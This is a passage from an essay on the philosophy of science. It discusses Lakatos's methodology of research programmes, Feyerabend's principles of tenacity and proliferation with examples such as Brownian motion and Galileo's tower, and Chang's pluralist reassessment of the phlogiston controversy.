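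Lakatos had already begun in 1970 to loosen the requirement that a new fact be unknown before the theory that predicts it. Johann Balmer had published a formula in 1885 for the wavelengths of certain lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and Niels Bohr's model of the atom implied the same formula in 1913. Lakatos argued that Bohr had still predicted a new fact, because Balmer's formula was about lines of light, whereas Bohr's result was about the energies of electrons in different orbits. This argument is risky, since almost any theory gives old facts a new interpretation. Lakatos limited it by saying that such a fact looks new only in retrospect, once the programme has succeeded in other ways. Bohr's programme did succeed in predicting further series of lines, and Lakatos credits Theodore Lyman, Frederick Brackett and August Pfund with finding one each between 1914 and 1924.

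### Prout's programme and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 William Prout, a physician, proposed in an anonymous paper that the atoms of all elements consist of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many elements came close, but the Belgian chemist Jean Stas found that chlorine's was about 35.5 times hydrogen's.

This looks like a simple refutation. Joseph Agassi, a former student of Popper's, used the case to argue that scientists sometimes do well to keep a hypothesis in the hope that the facts will adjust to it. Lakatos tried to explain how this could happen. He pointed out that Prout's claim was about pure elements, so it conflicts with Stas's figure only if Stas had weighed a pure element. Let T be Prout's claim and P the assumption that chemists' purification methods had left only one element in the flask.

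If T and P, then the atomic weight of the gas is a whole number. It is not a whole number. Therefore not both T and P.

Stas blamed T, and in 1860 he concluded that Prout's theory had no foundation. Prout's supporters blamed P and set out to improve the purification of chemical substances. Lakatos says they defeated one accepted theory of purification after another. The Swiss chemist Marignac answered Stas at once, granting that the experiments were exact but saying that nobody had ruled out imperfect methods as the cause of the remaining differences. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas. He argued in 1871 that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, people could separate them by density, and since nobody could, all of them must be alike.

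In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was right about this, but the methods of separation he proposed were not. The solution came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford's school, and in particular from Frederick Soddy. Chemists on both sides had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two different pure elements. Soddy and his colleagues recognized that atoms can differ in mass while behaving the same way in chemical reactions. Such atoms are called isotopes. About three quarters of the atoms in ordinary chlorine have a mass close to 35 and about a quarter have a mass close to 37, so the average is

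0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5.

Stas's measurement was accurate, but he had weighed a mixture. Soddy later compared the careful measurement of atomic weights in the nineteenth century to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

Lakatos's example of Prout's programme shows that an anomaly can last for almost a century and then turn out to result from a faulty auxiliary assumption. For three reasons, it gives weaker support to his stronger conclusion that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate the programme.

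Lakatos's history of Prout is partly invented. In the main text of both papers, Lakatos says Prout knew of many anomalies and blamed them on impure samples. In a footnote to the 1970 paper, he admits that this is "rational reconstruction rather than actual history". Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36. Lakatos thought a historian should first write the rational version and then compare it with what happened, but he said he was not seriously attempting the comparison in the 1970 paper.

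The programme also looks less progressive by Lakatos's own tests than his conclusion suggests. He credits it with better purification, but lists no novel facts that it predicted and chemists confirmed before 1910. He says Crookes's theories anticipated nothing new. He describes the decisive step as a side effect of progress in a distant programme, the study of the atom, and adds that Prout's supporters never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. A chemist who applied the two tests in 1890 could reasonably have called the programme degenerating.

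Finally, Prout was only partly right. Nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons (the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen), and their binding energy makes atomic masses differ slightly from exact multiples of hydrogen's. Modern physicists kept the idea that heavier atoms are built from a few light components but gave up the exact rule. The chemists who stayed with Prout's programme were therefore defending something worth keeping, although it differed somewhat from their original hard core.

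Lakatos did not think that every scientist had to stay with a programme. He remarked that setbacks of this kind lead many to leave for programmes that offer easier successes, and he attributed their departure to psychology. He did not consider that a chemist might have had good reasons to leave, such as a more promising problem elsewhere, while still thinking that Prout might be right.

### Why a programme needs rivals

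Lakatos held that a failed prediction is never enough to eliminate a theory. Scientists should count a theory T as falsified only when someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

1. T′ predicts facts that are improbable given T, or that T rules out.
2. T′ explains everything that T explained successfully, within the limits of observational error.
3. Observations have confirmed some of the additional predictions.

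General relativity met these conditions with respect to Newton's theory. It gives nearly the same orbits for most planets, but it also predicted that starlight would bend more than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers observed this in 1919. Lakatos applied the same standard to whole programmes. He held that scientists have an objective reason to drop a programme if a rival explains the programme's successes and anticipates more novel facts.

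On this view a test involves two competing theories and an experiment, whereas Popper had described a contest between one theory and the experiment. It also follows that nobody can recognize a decisive experiment when it happens. Michelson thought in 1881 that he had refuted the idea of a stationary ether, but Lorentz showed that he had miscalculated the expected effect by a factor of two. Michelson repeated the experiment with Morley in 1887, and most physicists went on trying to explain the result within the ether programme. People began to regard the experiment as the great negative result of the age only about twenty-five years later, when Einstein's programme had succeeded in many other ways.

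This gives Lakatos a strong reason to want rival theories early. If scientists can eliminate a theory only with a better one, they cannot wait until it is refuted to look for a replacement. Popper thought rivals might speed up the overthrow of a theory, but that experiments could overthrow it without them. Kuhn wanted scientists to produce alternatives only when a field is in crisis. Lakatos thought they should be trying to replace every theory, even those in no serious trouble, and he wrote that the proliferation of rival theories drives science more than anomalies do. Here he was close to Feyerabend, whom he quoted in support.

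A new programme usually starts at a disadvantage, because its rival has had decades to deal with anomalies. Lakatos therefore asked scientists to shelter a young programme for a while, even if it has not yet overtaken its rival, provided it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. His example was the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. It lagged for decades behind a theory of heat that did not involve molecules, then moved ahead in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid.

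He also saw some value in having at least a few people keep working on the old programme until it is exhausted, because the new one then has to account for everything the old one can do. So he gave reasons for both tenacity and proliferation, and they mainly concern which programmes to pursue. He even defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it.

The demand for a rival is harder to defend as a rule about belief. The philosopher Ian Hacking read Lakatos as saying that nobody should ever abandon a theory without a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos held this view, because he seems to have thought people could reasonably give up Marxism whether or not anyone had a progressive alternative. As a point about belief, that is surely right, because a person can conclude that a theory is false, or that there is no good reason to accept it, without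 knowing what is true instead.

### Musgrave's objection to hard cores

Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, objected that scientists did not treat hard cores as untouchable. The history of Newton's programme largely supports him. Clairaut proposed in 1747 that the inverse-square law needed an extra term, three years before he solved the problem of the Moon's perigee. Some astronomers tried a slightly different law to account for Mercury's motion. Le Verrier did protect the law of gravity, but he was willing to consider changing it as a last resort.

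Lakatos had qualified the negative heuristic himself. He wrote in a footnote that a hard core forms slowly, through trial and error, and he accepted that scientists might have to abandon it if the programme stopped anticipating novel facts. These qualifications make the negative heuristic a presumption in favour of the core. That fits the history better but is less distinctive, since Quine had already said that people prefer to change their less central beliefs.

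A softer core also makes it harder to say where one programme ends and another begins. Suppose an astronomer in 1890 proposed that gravity weakens very slightly faster than the inverse square of the distance. By Lakatos's definition, he would have left Newton's programme and started a rival, although he agreed with other Newtonians about nearly everything. Lakatos needs a way to decide such cases, because his condition for replacing a programme compares it with a rival.

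The tests of progress fare better because they apply as easily to a change in the law of gravity as to an extra planet. In both cases we can check whether the change predicted anything new and whether observations confirmed the prediction. On Zahar's criterion, an astronomer who chose the new exponent to fit Mercury could not count Mercury's motion as support for the change, and would need a successful prediction about something else.

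Musgrave's objection is therefore strongest against the negative heuristic as a rule for every member of a programme. Most Newtonians left the law of gravity alone while a few tried modifying it, and Newtonian astronomy did not suffer as a result. If everyone had followed the rule strictly, those few would have had to stop or regard themselves as outsiders.

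## Feyerabend on tenacity and proliferation

Lakatos wanted scientists to protect struggling programmes and to develop rivals to successful ones. Feyerabend called these practices tenacity and proliferation, and tried to explain why each needs the other. He studied under Popper at the London School of Economics in the 1950s. Motterlini (2007), in *P. K. Feyerabend*, describes him as a sincere but unorthodox falsificationist who already thought it rational to keep working on a theory despite its difficulties. Feyerabend set out both principles in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), his reply to Kuhn.

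### Why tenacity needs proliferation

Tenacity, in Feyerabend's sense, means sticking to the theory that promises the most fruitful results, even when it faces considerable difficulties. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed the weaker rule that scientists should keep a theory unless it becomes inconsistent with the data, but Feyerabend wanted them to keep it even then.

One reason for tenacity is that scientists can improve a theory until it explains the facts that once counted against it. Another is that experimental results can be wrong. Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment and got results that disagreed with special relativity, and physicists took about twenty-five years to explain them satisfactorily. Anyone who had abandoned relativity over those results in the meantime would have been relying on an experimental error.

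Feyerabend thought the most important reason for tenacity was that researchers rely on other sciences to test a theory. An astronomer who tested Copernicus's system in 1610 had to assume something about how the atmosphere affects light, how objects fall on a moving Earth, and how the eye forms an image through a telescope. Nobody could expect all these subjects to improve as soon as someone proposed a new astronomy. A good new theory may conflict with plain facts because the other sciences needed to test it are not yet developed enough. Tenacity gives its supporters time to develop the missing theories and instruments.

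A scientist who follows the principle of tenacity can no longer drop a theory because of facts alone. Feyerabend argued that scientists need a second theory to abandon the first without violating the principle. Suppose physicists hold a theory T with well-known difficulties, and someone develops a rival, T′, that makes the difficulties look worse and also offers a way to solve them. T′ is now the more promising of the two, so a physicist who wants to work on the most promising theory will move to it. Feyerabend therefore added the principle of proliferation, according to which scientists should develop such rivals even when the accepted theory seems fully justified.

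In *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend's Pluralism*, Oliveira stresses that Feyerabend always coupled proliferation with tenacity. Proliferation needs tenacity because a new theory usually starts with more difficulties than the old one. Inventing rivals would achieve little if their inventors dropped them at the first failed prediction.

The argument requires a way to compare how promising two theories are. Feyerabend gave no measure of promise in 1970, and he objected to Lakatos's tests of progress because they have no time limit.

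One person would find it hard to follow both tenacity and proliferation fully, since hard work on one theory leaves little time for inventing others. A community can follow both more easily. Feyerabend thought knowledge grows through the interplay of "various tenaciously held views", and on this picture each scientist can be stubborn about one theory while other scientists defend different ones.

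### The consistency condition

Feyerabend developed his case for rivals in *Against Method*, which he published in 1975 and revised twice. In the third edition of *Against Method* (1993) he criticizes what he calls the consistency condition, the demand that new hypotheses agree with accepted theories. The demand sounds prudent, but it would have excluded Newton's theory. Galileo's law of free fall makes the acceleration of a falling body constant. On Newton's theory it decreases with distance from the Earth's centre, so that at a small height h above the ground

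g(h) ≈ g(0) × (1 − 2h/R),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. At the top of a tower 100 metres high, the difference is about 0.003 per cent. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have measured it. The same observations supported both laws, although the laws contradict each other. Anyone who rejected Newton's theory for contradicting Galileo's would have been favouring Galileo's law only because it was older.

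Feyerabend saw that this does not yet give scientists a reason to invent rival theories. A defender of the condition can reply that a new theory with no better support than the old one wastes time and labour, and that scientists should look for new facts instead. This defender assumes that the facts relevant to a theory are available whether or not anyone considers an alternative to it. Feyerabend called this assumption the autonomy principle and argued that it is false, because scientists can find some refuting facts only with the help of a rival theory.

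### Brownian motion and the second law

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1828 the botanist Robert Brown published an account of microscopic particles that jiggle in water without ever coming to rest. According to the second law of thermodynamics, as physicists understood it in the late nineteenth century, no machine can draw heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. A Brownian particle does this on a tiny scale. The water's resistance ought to stop it, but heat from the water keeps it moving.

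Feyerabend asked whether physicists could have shown this using only the classical theory, which described heat without mentioning molecules. They would have had to follow the particle's exact motion to calculate the changes in its kinetic energy and the energy it lost to the water's resistance. They would also have had to measure the heat passing in and out of the surrounding water to show that this heat supplied the energy for the motion. He argued that the laws of nature prevent both measurements from being precise enough. Sirtes and Oberheim add in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* that the measuring instruments would disturb the system.

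The kinetic theory, with its moving molecules, gave physicists something easier to measure. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far a particle should drift from its starting point. In modern notation, for a sphere of radius r in a liquid of viscosity η at absolute temperature T,

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt, with D = kT/(6πηr).

Here x is the distance the particle has drifted in one direction after time t, ⟨x²⟩ is the average of x² over many particles, and k is Boltzmann's constant. An experimenter who uses this formula needs only the particle's position at intervals, not its speed or exact path. For a particle one thousandth of a millimetre across in water, Einstein calculated a typical drift of 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in one second and, because the drift grows with the square root of the time, about 6 thousandths in a minute.

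Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions about Brownian motion in experiments between 1908 and 1911. People had been observing the motion for eighty years, but Sirtes and Oberheim argue that these observations lacked significance until Einstein made a quantitative prediction about them. Einstein had also stated in advance what each result would mean. If the particles moved as he predicted, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true even for bodies large enough to see in a microscope. If they did not, this would be a strong argument against the kinetic theory. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of atomism, eventually accepted that classical thermodynamics had only limited validity. Physicists restricted the second law to systems large enough for molecular fluctuations to be negligible.

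Tenacity and proliferation both played a part in this episode. Supporters of the kinetic theory had kept developing it during the decades when it lagged behind. Their opponents were tenacious too, and tried to explain Brownian motion by surface tension, electrical forces or small currents in the liquid.

### Did anyone need the kinetic theory?

In *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, Ronald Laymon (1977) argued that physicists did not need a rival theory to refute the second law of thermodynamics, because they could justify descriptions of Brownian motion that refute it directly. He also argued that no one at the time thought a rival theory necessary for this, though he granted that a successful one adds inductive support to such descriptions. His case rests on experiments that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy reported from 1888. Gouy tested possible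 outside causes of the motion one by one and found that none affected it. He concluded that the particles moved without any outside source of energy, contrary to the second law.

Feyerabend's defenders have made two replies. Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, argues that nobody had refuted the second law before physicists confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and that nobody could have refuted it without confirming some rival theory's predictions. Gouy had ruled out only the causes he knew about, and an unknown source of energy could have been driving the particles. X-rays were not discovered until seven years after he first drew his conclusion.

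Sirtes and Oberheim point out that Gouy was a fervent atomist. They think he was confident that he had excluded every other explanation only because he already believed in the kinetic one. His results did not convince physicists who rejected atoms. The most widely accepted explanation after his experiments was still Sigmund Exner's, that small currents in the liquid push the particles about. Henri Poincaré discussed Gouy's results in 1904 and said that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would fail.

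This history supports Feyerabend's account of what persuaded physicists, but gives less support to the claim that they needed a rival theory. Couvalis's objection is not specific to Gouy's experiments because, as Duhem had pointed out, an unknown cause might lie behind almost any conflict between theory and observation. Gouy's atomism may explain why he did the experiments and trusted the result, but a physicist who rejected atoms could have repeated them and reasoned in the same way.

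The kinetic theory turned Brownian motion, a long-known oddity, into a decisive test, and this is enough to show that rivals can be worth developing before the accepted theory is in trouble. Feyerabend wrote that nobody knows whether physicists would have seen the relevance of Brownian motion without the kinetic theory, and he only guessed that they would have gone on treating it as an oddity.

Sirtes and Oberheim conclude that a single case of this kind refutes Kuhn's account of where anomalies come from and makes it reasonable to promote rivals to theories that face no serious difficulties. The first conclusion follows if Kuhn meant that every revolution grows out of failed puzzle-solving within the old paradigm. The second needs more evidence, because the value of the policy depends on how common such cases are. Mercury's excess motion was not such a case, since Le Verrier found it using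 only Newton's theory and good observations.

### Galileo and the tower

Feyerabend's longest example of tenacity is Galileo's defence of Copernicus. One of the best arguments that the Earth stands still was about a stone dropped from a tower. If the Earth turned, the tower would move east while the stone fell, and the stone would land to the west of it. The ground at the latitude of Pisa would be moving at about 335 metres per second, and a stone takes about 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres, so it should land roughly a kilometre from the tower. Instead, it lands at the foot. The argument convinced the astronomer Tycho Brahe, and Galileo himself had set it out in an early treatise.

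Galileo accepted the observation. In Feyerabend's reconstruction, he questioned the idea that the motion people saw was the whole of the stone's real motion. They had joined this idea to the observation so closely that they hardly noticed it. Feyerabend calls such ideas natural interpretations. Galileo gave the example of the Moon, which seems to follow someone walking along a street at night, gliding over the rooftops like a cat. The appearance is vivid, but everybody knows it is false.

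Galileo then substituted another interpretation, on which people notice only motion they do not share. If the Earth turns, then the stone, the tower and the observer are all moving east before anyone lets go of the stone, and the stone keeps its eastward motion as it falls. It should land at the foot of the tower whether or not the Earth turns, so the observation no longer counts against Copernicus, although it does not support him either.

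Galileo could not point to an established science of motion that justified this step. Descartes complained that he had "built without a foundation". According to Feyerabend, the first telescopic observations of the sky were also indistinct and sometimes contradictory, and Galileo had no theoretical reason to expect the telescope to give a true picture of distant objects. Someone who insisted on dropping any theory that conflicted with well-established observations would have dropped Copernicus's. Feyerabend concluded that the theory survived only because people frequently overruled reason.

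This conclusion goes too far if it is about what Galileo chose to work on. A person can reasonably develop a theory that the evidence does not yet favour, and Galileo's argument about the stone was a good reason not to treat the tower as a refutation. Feyerabend has a better case against Galileo's confidence that Copernicus was right, since the evidence for that was still incomplete. Tycho could also have appealed to tenacity to keep his well-developed theory despite its problems, so the principle does not settle which of them was right.

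### Mill and the value of disagreement

Feyerabend traced the idea behind proliferation, that knowledge grows through a struggle between alternatives, back to the early Greek philosophers, and credited John Stuart Mill with turning it into a general philosophy. In *On Liberty* (1859) Mill argued that an opinion people want to silence may be true or partly true, and that even a true belief becomes a dead dogma if nobody contests it. The last point gives scientists a reason to want rivals even to a well-supported theory.

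Feyerabend also took from Mill an account of how successful ideas become dogma. Supporters of a new doctrine have to argue for it carefully, because their audience is hostile. Once the doctrine has won, teachers pass it on without the arguments, and it restricts thought much as its predecessor did. Feyerabend added that by then its defenders can always point to achievements. But any view people have worked on for long enough has achievements, and without a serious competitor nobody can judge how impressive they are.

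Feyerabend also shared Mill's moral concern. In the 1970 essay, he called the happiness and full development of the individual the highest possible value. Proliferation allows people to follow their inclinations, and tenacity encourages them to develop those inclinations with the help of criticism. He was pleased that the arrangement he thought best for science was also the most humane.

Mill argues mainly for permitting alternatives, but Feyerabend often asked for more. Letting a colleague pursue an unpopular theory requires very little of other researchers. In *Against Method*, however, Feyerabend says that scientists who want to understand and test their own theories as fully as possible must introduce alternatives, which takes some of their time.

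### What "anything goes" means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, his papers of 1967 and 1968 recommended as many alternative theories as possible to maximize the chances of falsifying the existing ones. This rule was still Popperian in spirit. By 1969 he had given up trying to be an empiricist. In 1970 Lakatos cornered him at a party and suggested he write down his strange ideas, so that Lakatos could publish a reply alongside them. Lakatos died in 1974 before writing his half, and Feyerabend published *Against Method* alone, describing it as a letter to a friend.

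In the book he argues that, for any rule of scientific method, there are circumstances in which scientists do better to ignore it or even do the opposite. For instance, it may sometimes be wise to defend an ad hoc hypothesis, or one that contradicts well-established experimental results. He concludes that "anything goes" is the only principle that can be defended in all circumstances.

Many readers took this as advice to believe or do whatever they liked. In a later preface, Feyerabend said it was not a principle he held but the "terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". He also denied wanting to replace the usual rules with a new set that told scientists to contradict the evidence. Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, reads the book as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that derives something an opponent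 cannot accept from the opponent's own assumptions. Philosophers who insist on universal rules and also count Galileo's work as a triumph of reason will find that no rule with any content fits all the cases they admire.

On Farrell's reading, Feyerabend denied that fixed rules, valid at all times, determine which choices are rational, but he did not deny that scientists can be rational or that one theory can be better than another. His conclusion is a problem for anyone who thinks method consists of binding rules. It matters less to a scientist who only wants good advice, because advice can be useful and still have exceptions. For example, it is sensible to check the instrument before blaming the theory, even though the theory is sometimes at fault.

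The two principles must have exceptions too, so in *Against Method* Feyerabend makes his case for pluralism conditional. If scientists want their theories to be as testable as possible, they should develop rivals to them. Empiricists have to accept this by their own standards, but an engineer who needs a reliable calculation quickly does not.

### Scarce researchers and discarded theories

If scientists have no rule for when to reject a theory, they may end up reviving every theory anyone has ever held. The British philosopher Mary Hesse asked why, if any metaphysics is acceptable, scientists should not go back to Aristotle or Voodoo for criticism of modern science. Feyerabend replied that progress had often come from such returns to the past. Ancient Pythagoreans had held that the Earth moves, later astronomers dismissed the idea as ridiculous, and Copernicus revived it. Feyerabend added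 that scientists abandon theories long before they have fully explored them, and that most people who laugh at Voodoo know nothing about it.

Feyerabend also described how the Chinese Communist Party forced the revival of traditional medicine after 1954, against doctors who wanted to replace it with Western science. He thought the revival had revealed effects that Western medicine could not explain, and concluded that outside political pressure is sometimes necessary to create variety. He admitted that such pressure can go badly wrong, as it did when the Soviet state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. Old remedies have proved useful since. In the early 1970s, Tu Youyou's group in Beijing found the malaria drug artemisinin in a plant that traditional doctors had used for centuries, but they did so by extracting its active ingredient, the kind of analysis that Feyerabend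 expected to miss what was valuable in herbal medicine.

These cases show that a discarded idea can turn out to be valuable, which is a good reason not to forbid work on such ideas. They give little guidance about which discarded ideas are worth pursuing, because Feyerabend picked them knowing how they had turned out. He came to believe that no general guidance exists, and wrote in his introduction to the book's Chinese edition that there is no special way of weighing scientific promises and that scientists differ from other people here only in knowing more details. He inferred that the public should take part in deciding which research to support. These views are hard to reconcile with his principle of tenacity, which depends on scientists being able to pick out the most promising theory.

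Unlimited proliferation would also spread researchers thinly. If sixty researchers were divided evenly among thirty theories, each theory would have two. Tenacity is supposed to give a weak theory time to acquire instruments and supporting theories, but two people can rarely build them. Past a certain point, each new rival therefore makes it harder to be tenacious about the others. Feyerabend anticipated the complaint about wasted labour and answered it with the example of Brownian motion. The example shows that work on a rival theory can be productive, but not that work on a thirtieth theory would be as productive as work on a second.

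Sirtes and Oberheim defend proliferation by arguing that nobody can know what a field is missing until someone develops the alternatives. That is true, but it applies equally to every untried theory, so it cannot help a community choose among them.

Feyerabend's best answer comes from his own description of nineteenth-century physics. He thought the progress came from a minority of physicists who worked on rival theories, while most of their colleagues may well have continued with ordinary problems. A community could follow his principles in this way without scattering its effort. In his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he granted that the conservative part of science almost always outweighs the critical part, but said he was not investigating its size. He therefore left open how many researchers a community should assign to rival theories.

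## Chang's pluralism and the case of phlogiston

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, agrees with Feyerabend that science needs rival theories, but he does not think every theory deserves a place. *The Tory Interpretation of History* (Gordin, 2014), a review of Chang's book *Is Water H2O?* (2012), quotes his slogan, "Many things go". His best-known case is phlogiston, a theory most people remember only as a mistake. He thinks chemists abandoned it too early in the late eighteenth century, and that chemistry was worse off as a result.

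### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) took the name "phlogiston" from the Greek word for combustible and used it for a substance that he thought escapes from things when they burn. On this theory, metals also contain phlogiston. A metal that rusts, or crumbles to powder in a fire, loses its phlogiston and leaves an earthy substance that chemists called a calx. Smelters reverse the process by heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston and passes it to the calx.

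Metal → calx + phlogiston.
Calx + phlogiston (from charcoal) → metal.

Chemists could therefore explain burning, rusting and smelting with a single idea. They could also explain why metals resemble one another, since phlogiston was supposed to make all of them shiny and easy to shape. The English chemist Joseph Priestley (1733–1804) used it to explain why a flame in a closed vessel goes out before the fuel has run out. He thought the air in the vessel could absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston.

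But metals gain weight when they turn into calx, which is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. Others proposed, more reasonably, that phlogiston leaves the metal while something heavier from the air joins it.

### Lavoisier's system and Cavendish's reply

Antoine Lavoisier (1743–1794) began working on the weight problem in Paris in 1772. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) describes how Lavoisier heated phosphorus and sulphur under an inverted glass standing in water. They gained weight, and the volume of air in the glass shrank. In three sealed notes to the French Academy, Lavoisier first claimed that burning phosphorus absorbs air, then added that it also releases phlogiston, and finally suggested that he could explain the result without phlogiston.

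In August 1774, Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that scored four to five times better than ordinary air on his test of air quality. He called it dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier repeated the experiment and later named the gas oxygen. In Lavoisier's theory, a metal loses nothing when it turns into calx.

Metal + oxygen → calx.

Inflammable air, now called hydrogen, gave Lavoisier more trouble. In 1783 Priestley used a large lens to heat the calx of lead in this gas. The gas disappeared and the calx turned into metal. Priestley then believed that inflammable air was pure phlogiston, so he seemed to have watched a calx absorb phlogiston and become a metal. Henry Cavendish had found that a spark turns a mixture of inflammable air and dephlogisticated air into water, and Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. On this view, oxygen from Priestley's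 calx had combined with the hydrogen to make water, which Priestley had missed because he had collected his gas over water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water.

Cavendish, however, drew a different conclusion, and in 1784 he published a new version of the phlogiston theory. He kept water as an element. Inflammable air was water with added phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air was water that lacked phlogiston. If W stands for water and φ for phlogiston, and we ignore the exact proportions, the spark experiment becomes

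(W + φ) + (W − φ) = 2W.

The same theory takes care of the weight problem. When a metal M absorbs dephlogisticated air,

M + (W − φ) = (M − φ) + W.

In Cavendish's theory, the metal has lost phlogiston and gained water, and the water accounts for the extra weight. He saw that his theory and Lavoisier's would therefore be very hard to tell apart by experiment. He stayed with phlogiston because he thought it explained the phenomena at least as well.

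In 1785 Lavoisier staged a public demonstration in which steam passed through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings. The iron became heavier and inflammable air came out at the other end. The two weights together matched the weight of the water that had disappeared. Lavoisier reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. The demonstration convinced many of those present, but many phlogistonists doubted that he could be so precise. They were right about that, since the modern figure is about 0.888. Cavendish's theory also covers the result, because the iron can give its phlogiston to some of the water and take up the rest:

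M + 2W = (M − φ + W) + (W + φ).

Lavoisier attacked phlogiston only cautiously until 1785, when he called it imaginary in a paper. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, a general sense of crisis then spread among French chemists. In France, therefore, the rival theory came before the crisis and did much to cause it, as Feyerabend would have predicted, whereas Kuhn would have expected the crisis to come first.

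### Problems for Lavoisier

Lavoisier's system also had serious anomalies, and Chang (2010) complains in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that philosophers and historians have tended to play them down. "Oxygen" means "acid-former", and Lavoisier believed that every acid contains it. Nobody could extract oxygen from muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, but Lavoisier was confident that better techniques would succeed, and he put the supposed remainder, the "muriatic radical", in his table of elements. The English chemist Humphry Davy later argued that muriatic acid consists of hydrogen and chlorine alone. Lavoisier had also expected burning inflammable air to produce an acid, and had tried repeatedly to find one.

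Lavoisier explained the heat of a fire by caloric, a weightless fluid. He held that oxygen gas was a compound of oxygen and caloric, and that a burning body took the oxygen and set the caloric free. Claude-Louis Berthollet, who later became one of Lavoisier's closest allies, objected that gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, because its oxygen is already in solid form. Burning charcoal is also hard to explain this way, because it gives off a great deal of heat even though it produces a gas, which ought to keep its caloric.

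Caloric was as hypothetical as phlogiston and had some of the same functions. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who preferred the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat released in burning was "still phlogiston with its most distinguishing attributes".

Kusch thinks a list of Lavoisier's false beliefs is too narrow a measure of his achievement. He cites the historian Carleton Perrin, who argued that Lavoisier had started a powerful programme of research into combustion, respiration, fermentation and the composition of minerals. Later chemists corrected his errors without another upheaval. This is a good answer to anyone who judges Lavoisier only by modern chemistry. It is less relevant to what chemists knew in 1785, when much of the programme's success was still to come.

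### Systems of practice

Chang compares systems of practice rather than theories. He defines each one as "a coherent set of epistemic activities" that people perform to achieve certain aims. Epistemic activities are things people do to gain knowledge, such as weighing, classifying and predicting. Two groups of chemists can therefore differ in what they want to find out as well as in what they believe. In Chang's account, phlogistonists cared about explaining the weather and wanted their theories to be complete, while Lavoisier's side cared about the chemistry of salts and valued simplicity more.

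Chang calls his position active normative pluralism. It is normative because he recommends that science cultivate several systems of practice in each field, whether or not scientists already do so. It is active because he wants people to develop the alternatives, if necessary with support from society, and not merely tolerate them. Gordin quotes him as saying that a field with only one system is "quite likely not healthy". One of his reasons is humility, since he thinks the world is inexhaustibly complex and so no single approach is likely to reveal everything worth knowing.

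Chang distinguishes two kinds of benefit of pluralism. Benefits of toleration arise even if the systems do not interact. For example, physicists use classical mechanics for some problems and quantum mechanics for others, and they would lose a great deal if they had to choose one. Keeping several systems is also a hedge in case one fails.

Benefits of interaction require contact between the systems. Chang's example is Lavoisier, who took over Priestley's experimental results and reinterpreted them. Competition is another such benefit. Chang describes five systems that chemists used in the early nineteenth century to work out atomic weights, some of which made water HO and others H2O. Schummer (2013) is convinced that this competition was fruitful, but thinks the sharp division into five systems is exaggerated.

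### Did the evidence decide the matter?

Chang claims that the evidence available in the 1780s and 1790s did not show Lavoisier's system to be better than phlogiston theory, and that many chemists knew this. He also claims that chemistry would have advanced faster if phlogiston had survived. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, chemists might have had no decisive reason to drop phlogiston and still have gained nothing by keeping it.

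Chang most respects Alan Musgrave's 1976 philosophical account, which applies Lakatos's tests. Musgrave argued that the phlogiston programme was progressive until Priestley's experiment with lead in 1783, and that afterwards its supporters could only adjust it to fit new findings. Chang asks which novel predictions Lavoisier's side made after that date. Lavoisier had not predicted that burning hydrogen would produce water. He proposed that water is a compound to explain Cavendish's result, so the result was not novel for him either by date or by Zahar's criterion. Musgrave also cited a successful prediction that iron filings would rust in water and give off hydrogen, but Cavendish's theory makes the same prediction, as the equation for the gun barrel shows. Chang concludes that Lakatos's tests are inconclusive, and on these examples he seems to be right.

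Others have argued that Lavoisier's theory was simpler. The philosopher Andrew Pyle counted three factors in Lavoisier's explanation of combustion and four in the mixed theories that kept phlogiston alongside oxygen. Chang answers that Pyle left out light, which Lavoisier also listed as a substance, and that the number of substances is a poor basis for choosing a chemical theory.

The critics have a stronger case when they look at particular phlogiston theories. Geoffrey Blumenthal and the philosopher James Ladyman argued in 2017 that phlogiston theories developed serious internal problems between 1766 and 1791. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, for example, held that inflammable air is phlogiston and that it combines with dephlogisticated air to form fixed air, now called carbon dioxide. Cavendish had found that the same two gases form water. Kirwan suggested that they form water at high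 temperatures and fixed air at low ones, but nobody could produce fixed air this way. Cavendish considered the lack of experimental proof fatal to Kirwan's theory, and Lavoisier used it against Kirwan. Kirwan gave up in 1791, saying he knew of no clear and decisive experiment in his favour.

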